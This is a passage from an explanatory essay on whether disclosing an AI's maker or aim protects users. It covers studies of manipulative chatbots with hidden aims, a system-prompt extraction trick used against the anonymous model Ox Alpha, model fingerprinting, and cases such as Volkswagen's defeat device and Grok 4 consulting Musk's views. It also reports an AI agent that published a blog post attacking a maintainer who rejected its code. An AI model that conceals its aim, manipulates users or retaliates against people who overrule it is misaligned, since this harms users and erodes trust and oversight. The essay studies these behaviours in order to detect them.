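A third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Opinion in this group moved by only 6.3 points. Participants also judged the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

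Rauchfleisch and Jungherr described the chatbot in every group as coming from "a campaign promoting this policy", without naming the campaign. Knowing a machine's goal can therefore protect people even if they don't know whom it serves. This could help the owner of an unbranded robot, but somebody still has to obtain the robot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this kind of disclosure depends on what the operator chooses to report.

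Naming a person behind the machine may add little to the effect of warning people that it is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version also mentioned the possible political ties of Sam Altman, a founder of the company that makes ChatGPT, and included a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. The shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23% and the stronger one by 28%, a difference too small to attribute to the mention of Altman.

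DiGiuseppe and Robison gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings about the same chatbot, and found no clear difference in how well the warnings worked. The chatbot was instructed to be truthful and to argue for economists' consensus. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely gave up their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. A rumour about a robot's maker can thus make people reject good advice, and anyone can start such a rumour to discredit an honest robot.

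General warnings about a machine's behaviour have been disappointing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. One banner warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

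Much more specific warnings worked better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of the participants saw manipulative replies marked on screen after the third exchange. They could open a marked reply to see the suspect phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these notes and 3.3 points with them. Even with the notes, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They more often disputed what it had told them, asked for something more specific or carried on.

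The notes were accurate because the chatbot wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply and the screen displayed them, so the system did not have to detect them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, which is all the user of an unknown machine has. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately on the tactics in 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. For now, useful notes of this kind would need the maker's cooperation or an auditor who had already found the hidden aim.

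### When disclosure backfires

Li and Madarász showed in theory that disclosing a bias can hurt people who reason perfectly, and experiments suggest that it can also hurt people who don't. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure can also make the advice worse, because advisers who have admitted a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate. They also have a strategic reason to exaggerate if they expect listeners to discount the advice.

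Suppose a human repairer earns a commission on pumps and normally overstates their wear by 10 percentage points, and the owner believes the figure. Once the commission is public, the repairer overstates wear by 25 points and the owner, now suspicious, subtracts 10. The owner's error has grown from 10 points to 15, even though the owner now knows about the commission.

The same three researchers examined both causes of exaggeration in further experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later paper, presents more evidence of harmful effects. Other laboratories have had better results with disclosure. Cain and Banker review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). They note that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms can reduce the harm, but argue that disclosure looks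 best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has an interest in defending the 2005 result, but the argument fits the chatbot experiments fairly well. In those, disclosure worked when it showed people an order to conceal an aim or pointed to a manipulative phrase. A "Sponsored" label, which is closer to what real sellers provide, had no clear effect on which book people chose.

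The chatbot experiments are a weaker test of whether disclosure makes the adviser worse. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was not told which notice the user had seen, so it could not exaggerate in response. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots used nearly the same tactics with and without the labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But nobody was retraining those chatbots to recover lost sales. A company that kept adjusting its repair robot to sell more pumps might end up with one that exaggerated more after disclosure, even if nobody there had decided that it should.

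## Anonymous machines and how their makers were traced

No one can warn users about the company behind a machine until someone identifies that company. In 2026, developers tried several times to trace AI models whose makers had withheld their names and a software agent whose owner was unknown.

### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to AI models run by many companies. According to OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), a third-party provider had developed the model, was running it, and had chosen to stay anonymous during the preview. The provider would keep users' prompts and the model's replies but would not train on them.

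A day later, the developer Ben Davis was "99%" sure that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM family, made by the Beijing company Z.ai. Li Jia (李佳) describes the evidence in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude*. Davis sent Ox Alpha four test videos and counted the tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides its input) it used for each. The counts matched those of Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo. With 25 written prompts, the counts matched those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 except for a constant 75 extra tokens, which probably came from hidden text around each prompt. Ox Alpha also rejected audio, as Z.ai's model did, while a rival model from Xiaomi accepted it.

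Riley (2026), in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, reports that some testers instead suspected Xiaomi, which had released unnamed models before. One reading of the token counts pointed to OpenAI's cl100k_base encoding, which seemed odd for a Chinese model. But Z.ai had built the vocabulary of its earlier GLM-4 models partly from cl100k_base, so the clue fitted Z.ai as well. Another analysis of the tokens suggested Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers*, and by the weekend people had lost confidence in every theory. Vague posts by Google employees persuaded others that Ox Alpha was one of Google's Gemini models.

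The search-optimisation firm DEJAN got Ox Alpha to reveal its system prompt by asking how many words were in the previous message. To count them, the model copied the hidden text into its written reasoning, which DEJAN could read. According to DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, the prompt told the model to say that it was "ox-alpha", developed by an undisclosed organisation, and not to identify itself as any other model. DEJAN then sent the same text as an ordinary user message. The model replied that it could not take on a false identity and that it was GLM, made by Z.ai.

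The prompt was less dishonest than this reply makes it seem. Ox Alpha was the model's name on OpenRouter, and its developer was undisclosed, so the prescribed answer contained nothing false. The reply was also weak evidence by itself, because models can be wrong about their own names. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept identifying itself as Qwen.

A developer known as unclecode had meanwhile built a tool that sends nine technical probes to an anonymous model and compares its responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token counts. No other company's best candidate matched more than two of those four. Riley reports that unclecode warned that such matches "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", since a company can run two different models on the same system.

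On 26 August Z.ai confirmed through Bloomberg that it had made Ox Alpha, according to Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026). Z.ai's own post, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, gave the model its new name and mentioned the anonymous preview. Davis had identified the company correctly within about a day. But unclecode's caution was also justified, because Ox Alpha was a new model rather than GLM-5.3. Its architecture differed from that of Z.ai's earlier models, as SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) explains.

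### Counting tokens

Fingerprinting means identifying a model's origin from technical traces in its behaviour. Much of the Ox Alpha evidence came from token counts, which services report because they usually charge by the token. Each family of models has a tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens, and companies tend to keep the same one for a long time.

*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) applies this to an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter in February. For example, one tokenizer might treat "elephant" as a single token while another splits it into four. The tester sends "Hello", then "Hello elephant", and subtracts the first token count from the second. A hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens both times, so it cancels out. A difference of four tokens suggests that the model uses the second tokenizer.

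The developer who investigated Pony Alpha did this with 17 pieces of text and compared the results with four published tokenizers. The table gives some of the counts.

| Text | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A 15-digit number | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| A Russian greeting | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
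| Matches out of 17 | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The totals make the other tokenizers look closer to GLM-4's than they were, because six of the 17 texts gave the same count with every tokenizer. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen2.5 five, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 four each. The developer took the mismatch on the emoji as a sign that Z.ai had slightly updated its tokenizer, and guessed that Pony Alpha was the company's forthcoming GLM-5. Z.ai later confirmed the guess.

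The token counts identified only the model family. The developer relied on reports that Z.ai was about to release GLM-5 to identify the specific model. Token counts can also mislead, since another company can adopt a published tokenizer and a dishonest service can report false counts. The method can't be used on a household repair robot that only speaks to its owner, because the robot reports no token counts.

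### Hunter Alpha

Testers did worse with Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter in March 2026. Many mistook it for the next model they were then expecting from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Hunter Alpha also gave May 2025 as the end date of its training data, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave. About a week later Xiaomi announced that the model was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

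An expected release and a shared date are poor evidence because both could fit several companies. The case for Z.ai in August was better because it rested on measurements that rival models had failed to match. But those failures did not rule out the rivals. In Davis's video tests, GLM-4.6V, an older Z.ai model, behaved quite differently from Ox Alpha. A tester who had compared Ox Alpha only with that model might have wrongly ruled out Z.ai, and Xiaomi could likewise have changed how its next model handled video.

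### Comparing answers

Other fingerprinting methods use what a model writes. A language model asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100 will usually give some numbers far more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. If one model answers "42" in 30% of tries and another in 10%, a tester can tell them apart after roughly 40 questions, with about a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

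LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese published in 2025, works on this principle with a small set of carefully chosen questions. It turns the answers into lists of numbers and finds the closest match in a catalogue of about 52 models. According to Lasso Security, a firm that has used the method, its published accuracy is about 95% for a version that picks a model from the catalogue and 81% for a more flexible version that measures the distance to every model in it.

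DEJAN compared Ox Alpha's writing with that of other models by compressing it. A compression program saves space by storing repeated phrases only once, so two texts that share many phrases take up less space together than two that share few. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

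If two texts each compress to 100 kilobytes, the distance between them is 0.5 when they compress to 150 kilobytes together and 0.9 when they compress to 190. This method also attributed Ox Alpha to GLM.

A more formal approach tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The tester asks the suspect service and the official one the same questions many times. A statistical test then measures how often differences as large as those observed would arise by chance if both services ran the same model. This can show that a service is not running the model it advertises, but it does not identify what the service runs instead.

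### Models sold under another's name

The largest practical use of these methods so far has been against sellers who may be misrepresenting what they sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the official services are unavailable. It found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

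A seller can profit by advertising an expensive model and running a cheap one. Zhang and colleagues built six services to test how well fingerprinting detects this. Three ran the advertised model, and three secretly substituted another.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 96.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Test for equal answers | 88.3% | 4.7% | 18.7% |

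They then used LLMmap to check eight models from each of three real sellers. Of the 24 models, 11 (46%) failed the check, and another three gave answers unusually far from those of the official version. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, chance would account for about one failure. Two sellers' "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download, and one seller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which is also small.

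In four of the 11 failures, the seller seemed to be running a larger or newer model than the one it advertised. A seller trying to cheat would be unlikely to do this, so there may be a technical explanation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a match with another model is only probable evidence of what a seller is running and does not establish the seller's intent.

A service could also pass the test and still perform much worse than the original. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service. The versions from the three sellers each answered only about 37% correctly, yet LLMmap identified all three as Gemini-2.5-flash. The sellers may have been running the right model with different settings, or sending only some requests to it. If a seller sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, there is a 36% chance that a 20-question test will never reach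 that model.

An ordinary test of ability can also miss a substitution. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 45%, so a buyer who tested the supposed GPT-4o-mini on those questions would have had little reason to suspect the substitution. The gap was larger in competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

The buyers in this study could work out what a dishonest seller wanted without knowing who the seller was, because the motive was the difference in price. They also had the official model to compare with. The owner of an unbranded repair robot has neither advantage unless someone sells an official version of the same robot.

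### When there is no known relative

These methods all compare the unknown model with known ones. Davis could trace Ox Alpha because Z.ai had already released related models under its own name. If a new company had built everything from scratch, the counts would have matched no known model's, and testers would have learned only that the maker was none of those they had tried.

A method that must pick from a catalogue is riskier here, because it will name the closest model even if the right one is missing. The resemblance between the two sellers' "GPT-5" and GLM-4-9B may be an example. LLMmap measured distances of 20.9 and 23.5 between those sellers' answers and its record of GLM-4-9B, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5's answers and its record of GPT-5. This is good evidence that the sellers were not running GPT-5 in the normal way, but much weaker evidence that they were running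 GLM-4-9B.

Imitation can also mislead a tester. A company can cheaply acquire some of the abilities of a rival's model by training its own on that model's answers. The new model is likely to pick up the rival model's characteristic phrases and sometimes its name, so comparing their answers could point to the wrong maker. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research in which users found it hard to distinguish language services from copies trained on their outputs.

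A model trained on a rival's answers can keep its own tokenizer, so its token counts can still help identify its maker. Token counts can't distinguish between two companies that use the same tokenizer, but a shared tokenizer has less effect on a comparison of answers. The two kinds of evidence are therefore more convincing together than either is alone, and both pointed to Z.ai as the maker of Ox Alpha. A maker could still try to mislead testers by adopting a rival's tokenizer and training on the rival's answers.

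### Who was running it, and why

Developers could use Ox Alpha through OpenRouter and OpenCode, a coding program, but the public had no official website for chatting with the model. Between 20 and 26 August, Netcraft, an internet security company, counted 80 newly registered web addresses containing the model's name. Some led to unofficial chat pages that looked as if they might belong to the developer. On 26 August, Google's first result for the model was one of these pages, which invited visitors to paste in entire codebases.

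These sites passed visitors' questions to the real Ox Alpha and returned its answers. A fingerprinting test on any of them would have correctly traced the model to Z.ai. But Z.ai didn't run the sites, and whoever did could read everything visitors typed. Their independence became clear only when the free preview closed and the sites stopped working, one of them with a "404" error. Z.ai could hardly have demanded their removal earlier without revealing itself.

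Fingerprinting also could not explain why Z.ai had released the model anonymously. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that the company later described the preview as its first attempt to run a model on Chinese-made chips under heavy traffic. Ox Alpha did receive heavy traffic, processing about 23.2 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, twice as many as the next most popular model. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company itself.

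The name also did not settle what would happen to users' data. OpenRouter promised on its page that the provider would not train on prompts, but its broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training, and OpenCode advertised that its unnamed provider kept no data, according to Riley. The US government had put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, under its former name Zhipu AI, saying that it was helping to modernise China's military. An American firm might have wanted to know that before pasting its code into the model. The blacklisting is a reason to check the model for disloyalty, but it is not evidence of any.

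Since 26 August, a match with GLM-5.3-Flash has revealed even less, because Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. A pump manufacturer could build a repair robot on the model and train it to tell owners that working pumps need replacing. A perfect fingerprinting test would trace the robot's language model to Z.ai, which would know nothing about the scheme. The owner would have identified one of the robot's makers, but not the manufacturer that trained it to deceive.

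### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project required a human to be responsible for such contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name, alleging prejudice against AI and speculating that insecurity motivated the rejection.

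The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an AI agent on their own computers. Nobody had to register as its owner, so neither Shambaugh nor the readers of the post knew who had set it up or whether that person had ordered the attack.

Shambaugh examined the agent's public record on GitHub, where it had submitted its code. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack about eight hours in. No person keeps such hours, so software was probably doing most of the work. But a person could still have typed a single instruction to write the post and then left the agent to carry on.

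Shambaugh allowed for this, estimating a 75% chance that the agent had decided on the attack and written it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a human had written the post while pretending to be an AI. The last two add up to a one in four chance that a human had wanted the post written. These figures are the judgements of the attack's target, not the results of a calculation, but they seem reasonable on this evidence.

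The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. However, the agent's written instructions about its character told it to have strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right. If this account is true, the operator made a quarrel with somebody more likely but did not choose Shambaugh as the target.

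The operator also described switching the agent between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. A fingerprinting test might therefore have identified a different maker from one day to the next. Each result could have been correct, but there is no sign that any of those companies had an interest in Shambaugh's reputation. The instructions were far more informative about why the agent behaved as it did, but the public saw them only because the operator chose to share them. Because the operator stayed anonymous, nobody could check the rest of the story, such as whether the operator had an earlier grievance against the project.

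## Machines found to be serving their makers

The developers who traced Ox Alpha learned who had made it but found no sign that it was deceiving anyone. In the best-documented cases of machines accused of misleading people for someone's benefit, the makers' names were on the products. Investigators still had to find out what the machines were doing and whether anyone had intended it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

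From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software kept the exhaust's nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health, within the legal limit during a test but let them rise far above it in ordinary driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of these cars at about 590,000.

The software was simple. David Rejeski explains in the Environmental Law Institute's *When Cars Lie* (2017) that it used fixed rules to recognise a test and then changed the engine's settings. Recognising a test was fairly easy because the procedures were well known.

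The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, was trying to show that modern diesels were clean when it helped expose Volkswagen, as Fortune (2015) reports. It looked to American cars for proof because the US had stricter limits than Europe and Volkswagen's diesels regularly met them. In 2013 the ICCT and West Virginia University began measuring the exhaust of two Volkswagens and a BMW on the road with portable equipment. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxides that the US limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times.

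Those numbers did not prove fraud, since the two cars might have had faulty parts. But both met the limit in a laboratory, which faulty parts would not explain. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so it served as a rough control for the equipment.

The ICCT says it published the results in 2014, informed the Californian and federal regulators, and alerted Volkswagen to a possible problem. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted to using the software in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale. By then the first cars with it had been on the road for about six years.

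Regulators tested cars throughout that time without noticing the cheating. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, but testing more would not have helped, because the software detected the standard test. In ordinary driving, the cheating was so frequent and large that almost any road measurement would have revealed it. A backdoor is harder to find because its lies are rare and secretly triggered.

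Researchers later worked out how the software recognised a test. In 2017 a team led by Moritz Contag examined about 900 versions of engine-control software and found a probable cheating function in more than 400 of them. Volkswagen's version compared the distance the car had covered over time with the patterns that official tests follow. A programmer would hardly write such a comparison by accident, so the code is much stronger evidence of intent than the exhaust measurements.

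The code also had more than one maker. Bosch had developed the emissions-control programs for Volkswagen and, Rejeski reports, agreed to pay customers more than $300 million. A buyer who knew only the name on the car would not have known that Bosch was involved.

### Trains that stopped after a competitor's repair

Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag began failing after maintenance as early as 2021, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023). Four belonged to Lower Silesian Railways, which had sent them to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). When there were too few working trains to run the service, an employee searched online for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

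Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' on-board computers and reverse-engineered it, working out from the machine code what it did. The group reported finding deliberate locks that disabled a train under certain conditions, which seemed designed to occur when the train had been through an independent workshop. SPS alleges that the software stored particular locations for this purpose, and RAILTARGET describes a function that was supposed to stop a train after a million kilometres. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings trustworthy. The hackers got the trains running again, and the story became public in late 2023, about two years after the failures began.

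Newag denies the findings. It maintains that SPS could not carry out the repairs and invented a conspiracy to explain its failure, and it accuses the hackers of interfering with the trains and infringing its copyright. SPS had its own reasons to blame Newag, since it competes with Newag for repair work and had customers waiting for their trains. But Newag also had a possible motive, because customers go back to the manufacturer when a train stops working after a competitor services it.

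If the locks exist, Newag's staff, an outsider with access to the software or the hackers themselves could have put them there. Newag states in its copyright claim that the hackers, Dragon Sector, installed no modified software, which makes it hard to blame them. Newag has a legal reason to take this position, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that someone who lawfully buys a program may decompile it to correct errors, and Newag argues in effect that the hackers corrected none. But Newag has also claimed that they did modify the software, and Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* points out the inconsistency.

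After the news reports, other railway companies with Newag trains described similar experiences. Their accounts are hard to reconcile with the theory that one workshop was covering up its own incompetence. But the publicity may have led some of those companies to blame sabotage for ordinary faults, so examining the software on trains that neither SPS nor Dragon Sector had touched would provide better evidence.

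Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of keeping the trains out of service. The copyright case began in August 2024. According to Techdirt, Newag is demanding $1.7 million in one court for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and $1.36 million in another for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025), last updated in May 2026, still describes an open dispute.

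### What Unitree's robots transmit

In September 2025 the robot-security firm Alias Robotics reported that the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, sent data to remote servers every five minutes without telling its operator. A longer paper by the firm includes recordings of the network traffic, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from CIIRC at the Czech Technical University. If the findings are right, the G1's behavior is close to Danaher's example of a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

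Accounts differ on what the data contained. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* describes an allegation that the robot regularly sent audio, video, location and sensor information. Red Hot Cyber says only that the data could include audio, video and spatial information. A manufacturer might collect battery and motor readings every five minutes to maintain its robots, but it would need a much better reason to collect audio from a home.

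Unitree disputes Alias Robotics' account and says that it does not collect private or sensitive data without authorisation. That could be true even if its robots regularly send data that the company does not regard as private, or that customers authorised by accepting its terms. Alias Robotics also has an interest, since it develops software for defending robots and used these findings to argue that robots need it. Anyone with a G1 can check these accounts independently by connecting the robot to a network they control and recording when it sends data and to what address, although encryption may hide the contents.

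The traffic alone doesn't show why the robot sends the data. The same examination found that every G1 used the same built-in encryption key and that anyone within Bluetooth range could take control of the robot, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. A company that wanted secret access for itself would have little reason to let strangers in, so this flaw looks more like carelessness. But one of the researchers who reported the flaws had already found a backdoor in an earlier Unitree robot, and Red Hot Cyber leaves open whether the cause was negligence or intent. Researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and by July the company had reportedly stopped replying. It later acknowledged the flaws and said it had begun to fix them.

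### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

Within days of xAI releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. The model displayed a summary of its reasoning and searches. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering.

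Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. He suspected that the model had inferred whose opinion to look up from the facts that xAI had made it and that Musk owned xAI. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, could produce a very different response. This informal matched control suggests that the behaviour depended on the model's representation of its own identity.

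xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI said that it had changed the model's instructions to stop this.

The explanation fits the evidence, but a company that had deliberately trained the model to have this preference would have had good reason to give the same explanation. Willison's test could not rule out deliberate training, because a system prompt contains no record of what happened in training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the case, without naming the model or the person, to argue that such loyalties deserve attention. Under the stricter definition, however, Grok's behaviour was a secret loyalty only if someone put it there on purpose.

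Users detected it quickly because they could see Grok's searches. If xAI had hidden them, a tester could have compared Grok's answers with Musk's posts on many subjects, but would first have had to think of Musk as a possible influence. Even then, agreement would have been ambiguous, because Musk shares many opinions with millions of other people.

### Chinese models and state positions

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

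The newest official scores date from December 2025 and cover Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to CAISI, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have measured about a quarter of the rate found in Chinese. CAISI had added questions since its September report, so the two reports' scores are not directly comparable.

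CAISI's later reports on Chinese models contain no such scores. Its May 2026 report assessed the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its July report (CAISI, 2026) covered the abilities, safeguards and security of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Congressman Khanna (2026) objected that the administration's own AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and party talking points "as appropriate". The official scores therefore describe models that are now more than a year old.

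More recently, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China for the private testing company Vals AI. Most models gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that a company in the US was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. They more often endorsed China's official position, which is harder for a user to notice than a refusal.

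The maker's nationality did not reliably predict a model's individual answers. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3-Flash, previously known as Ox Alpha, whether China violates human rights, it replied "Yes" and listed the major areas in which others had documented violations. A tester who had asked Ox Alpha that question while it was anonymous might have wrongly ruled out a Chinese company. Some models from outside China also occasionally repeated party narratives.

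Chinese companies are subject to public content regulations, some of which cover political subjects, and these are the best evidence that the companies intend their models to favor Beijing. A company that does so may be complying with the law rather than pursuing a goal of its own, in which case the state is the principal. The models' answers are weaker evidence of intent. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Their American makers are very unlikely to have wanted this. The models probably absorbed the lean from Chinese-language text, much of which comes from state media. Chinese models must absorb some of their lean in the same way, so only part of it can be evidence of deliberate training.

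Users can get these answers without knowing that they are using a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warn in a joint report that companies can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Alibaba's Qwen has been downloaded over 3 billion times, and its users include Airbnb and Uber, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's protests in 2019, but a customer changing a holiday booking would have no reason to ask about it.

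Researchers disagree about how much of the lean remains when another company adapts a model. Developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it in tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model derived from it said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Ozerov found that some adapted versions of Qwen had less of the lean but occasionally showed traces of it. A product's behaviour therefore has to be tested directly, even when its owner knows which model it uses.

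### How much knowing the maker helped

These cases show whether the investigators needed to know what the maker wanted. They cannot directly show how well the investigators would have done against an unknown maker, because the maker was known in every case.

| Case | What exposed it | Time taken | Needed the maker's interest? | Best evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Exhaust measurements on the road | About six years | No | Company's admission and the code |
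| Newag | Reverse engineering | About two years | No | The reported locks, though Newag denies writing them |
| Unitree | Recorded network traffic | About a year | No | None, and the company disputes the finding |
| Grok 4 | Searches visible to users | Days | No | None, and xAI calls it unintended |
| Chinese models | Questions about politics | Weeks or less | Yes, to choose the questions | Public regulations |

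In the first four cases, investigators could have found the decisive evidence without knowing who made the product. The ICCT had expected the opposite of what it found. A portable analyser gives the same reading whether or not the tester knows who built the engine, and investigators can copy a train's software without knowing who wrote it. If Dragon Sector's account is right, the locks also pointed to who would benefit, because they disabled trains after visits to independent workshops.

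Testing the Chinese models was different, because CAISI built its questions around the positions of a government it already suspected. A tester without a suspect would have had to cover far more subjects, and might have asked in the wrong language.

Knowing who the maker was became more useful once the facts were established. Volkswagen confessed because regulators could stop it from selling cars, a threat they could not have made against an anonymous manufacturer. People could at least ask xAI and Unitree for an explanation. An owner who caught an unbranded repair robot in a lie might have nobody to question or sue.

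### Cases nobody has found

These examples probably make detection look easier than it is, because a deception that succeeds completely never becomes a known case. For example, half of all deceptive machines might misreport something outsiders can measure, such as exhaust emissions, while the other half mislead people in ways that are hard to check, such as omitting a cheaper option. If outsiders exposed 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, measurable deceptions would make up 94% of the known cases. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that measurement nearly always works, although more than half of the deceptive machines would remain undetected.

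Diesel cars offer some evidence of how many cases can remain unproven. The ICCT later collected about 1,400 official tests of European diesels approved before road testing became part of EU certification. Around 42% exceeded a threshold for "extreme" emissions. *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars* (2023) treats this as a sign that a prohibited device is almost certainly present, but exhaust measurements alone don't prove that each manufacturer cheated. EU law also prohibits some software that reduces pollution controls in ordinary weather without recognising a test, so many of these cars may have used something less blatant than Volkswagen's scheme. Even if the ICCT is right about only a fraction of them, Volkswagen was far from the only manufacturer to use a prohibited device.

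The time it took to expose Volkswagen is also misleading as an average for such schemes, because it comes from one that someone eventually found. Researchers discovered it by accident while looking for clean diesels. Schemes that no such accident exposed would have lasted longer.

Investigators also find more cases where they look harder. The AI Action Plan's instruction to CAISI concerns Chinese models and Chinese positions. CAISI used American models only as a comparison, and its scores would not reveal an American model that favoured the US government, the model's maker or an advertiser.

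## Rules that make makers identify themselves

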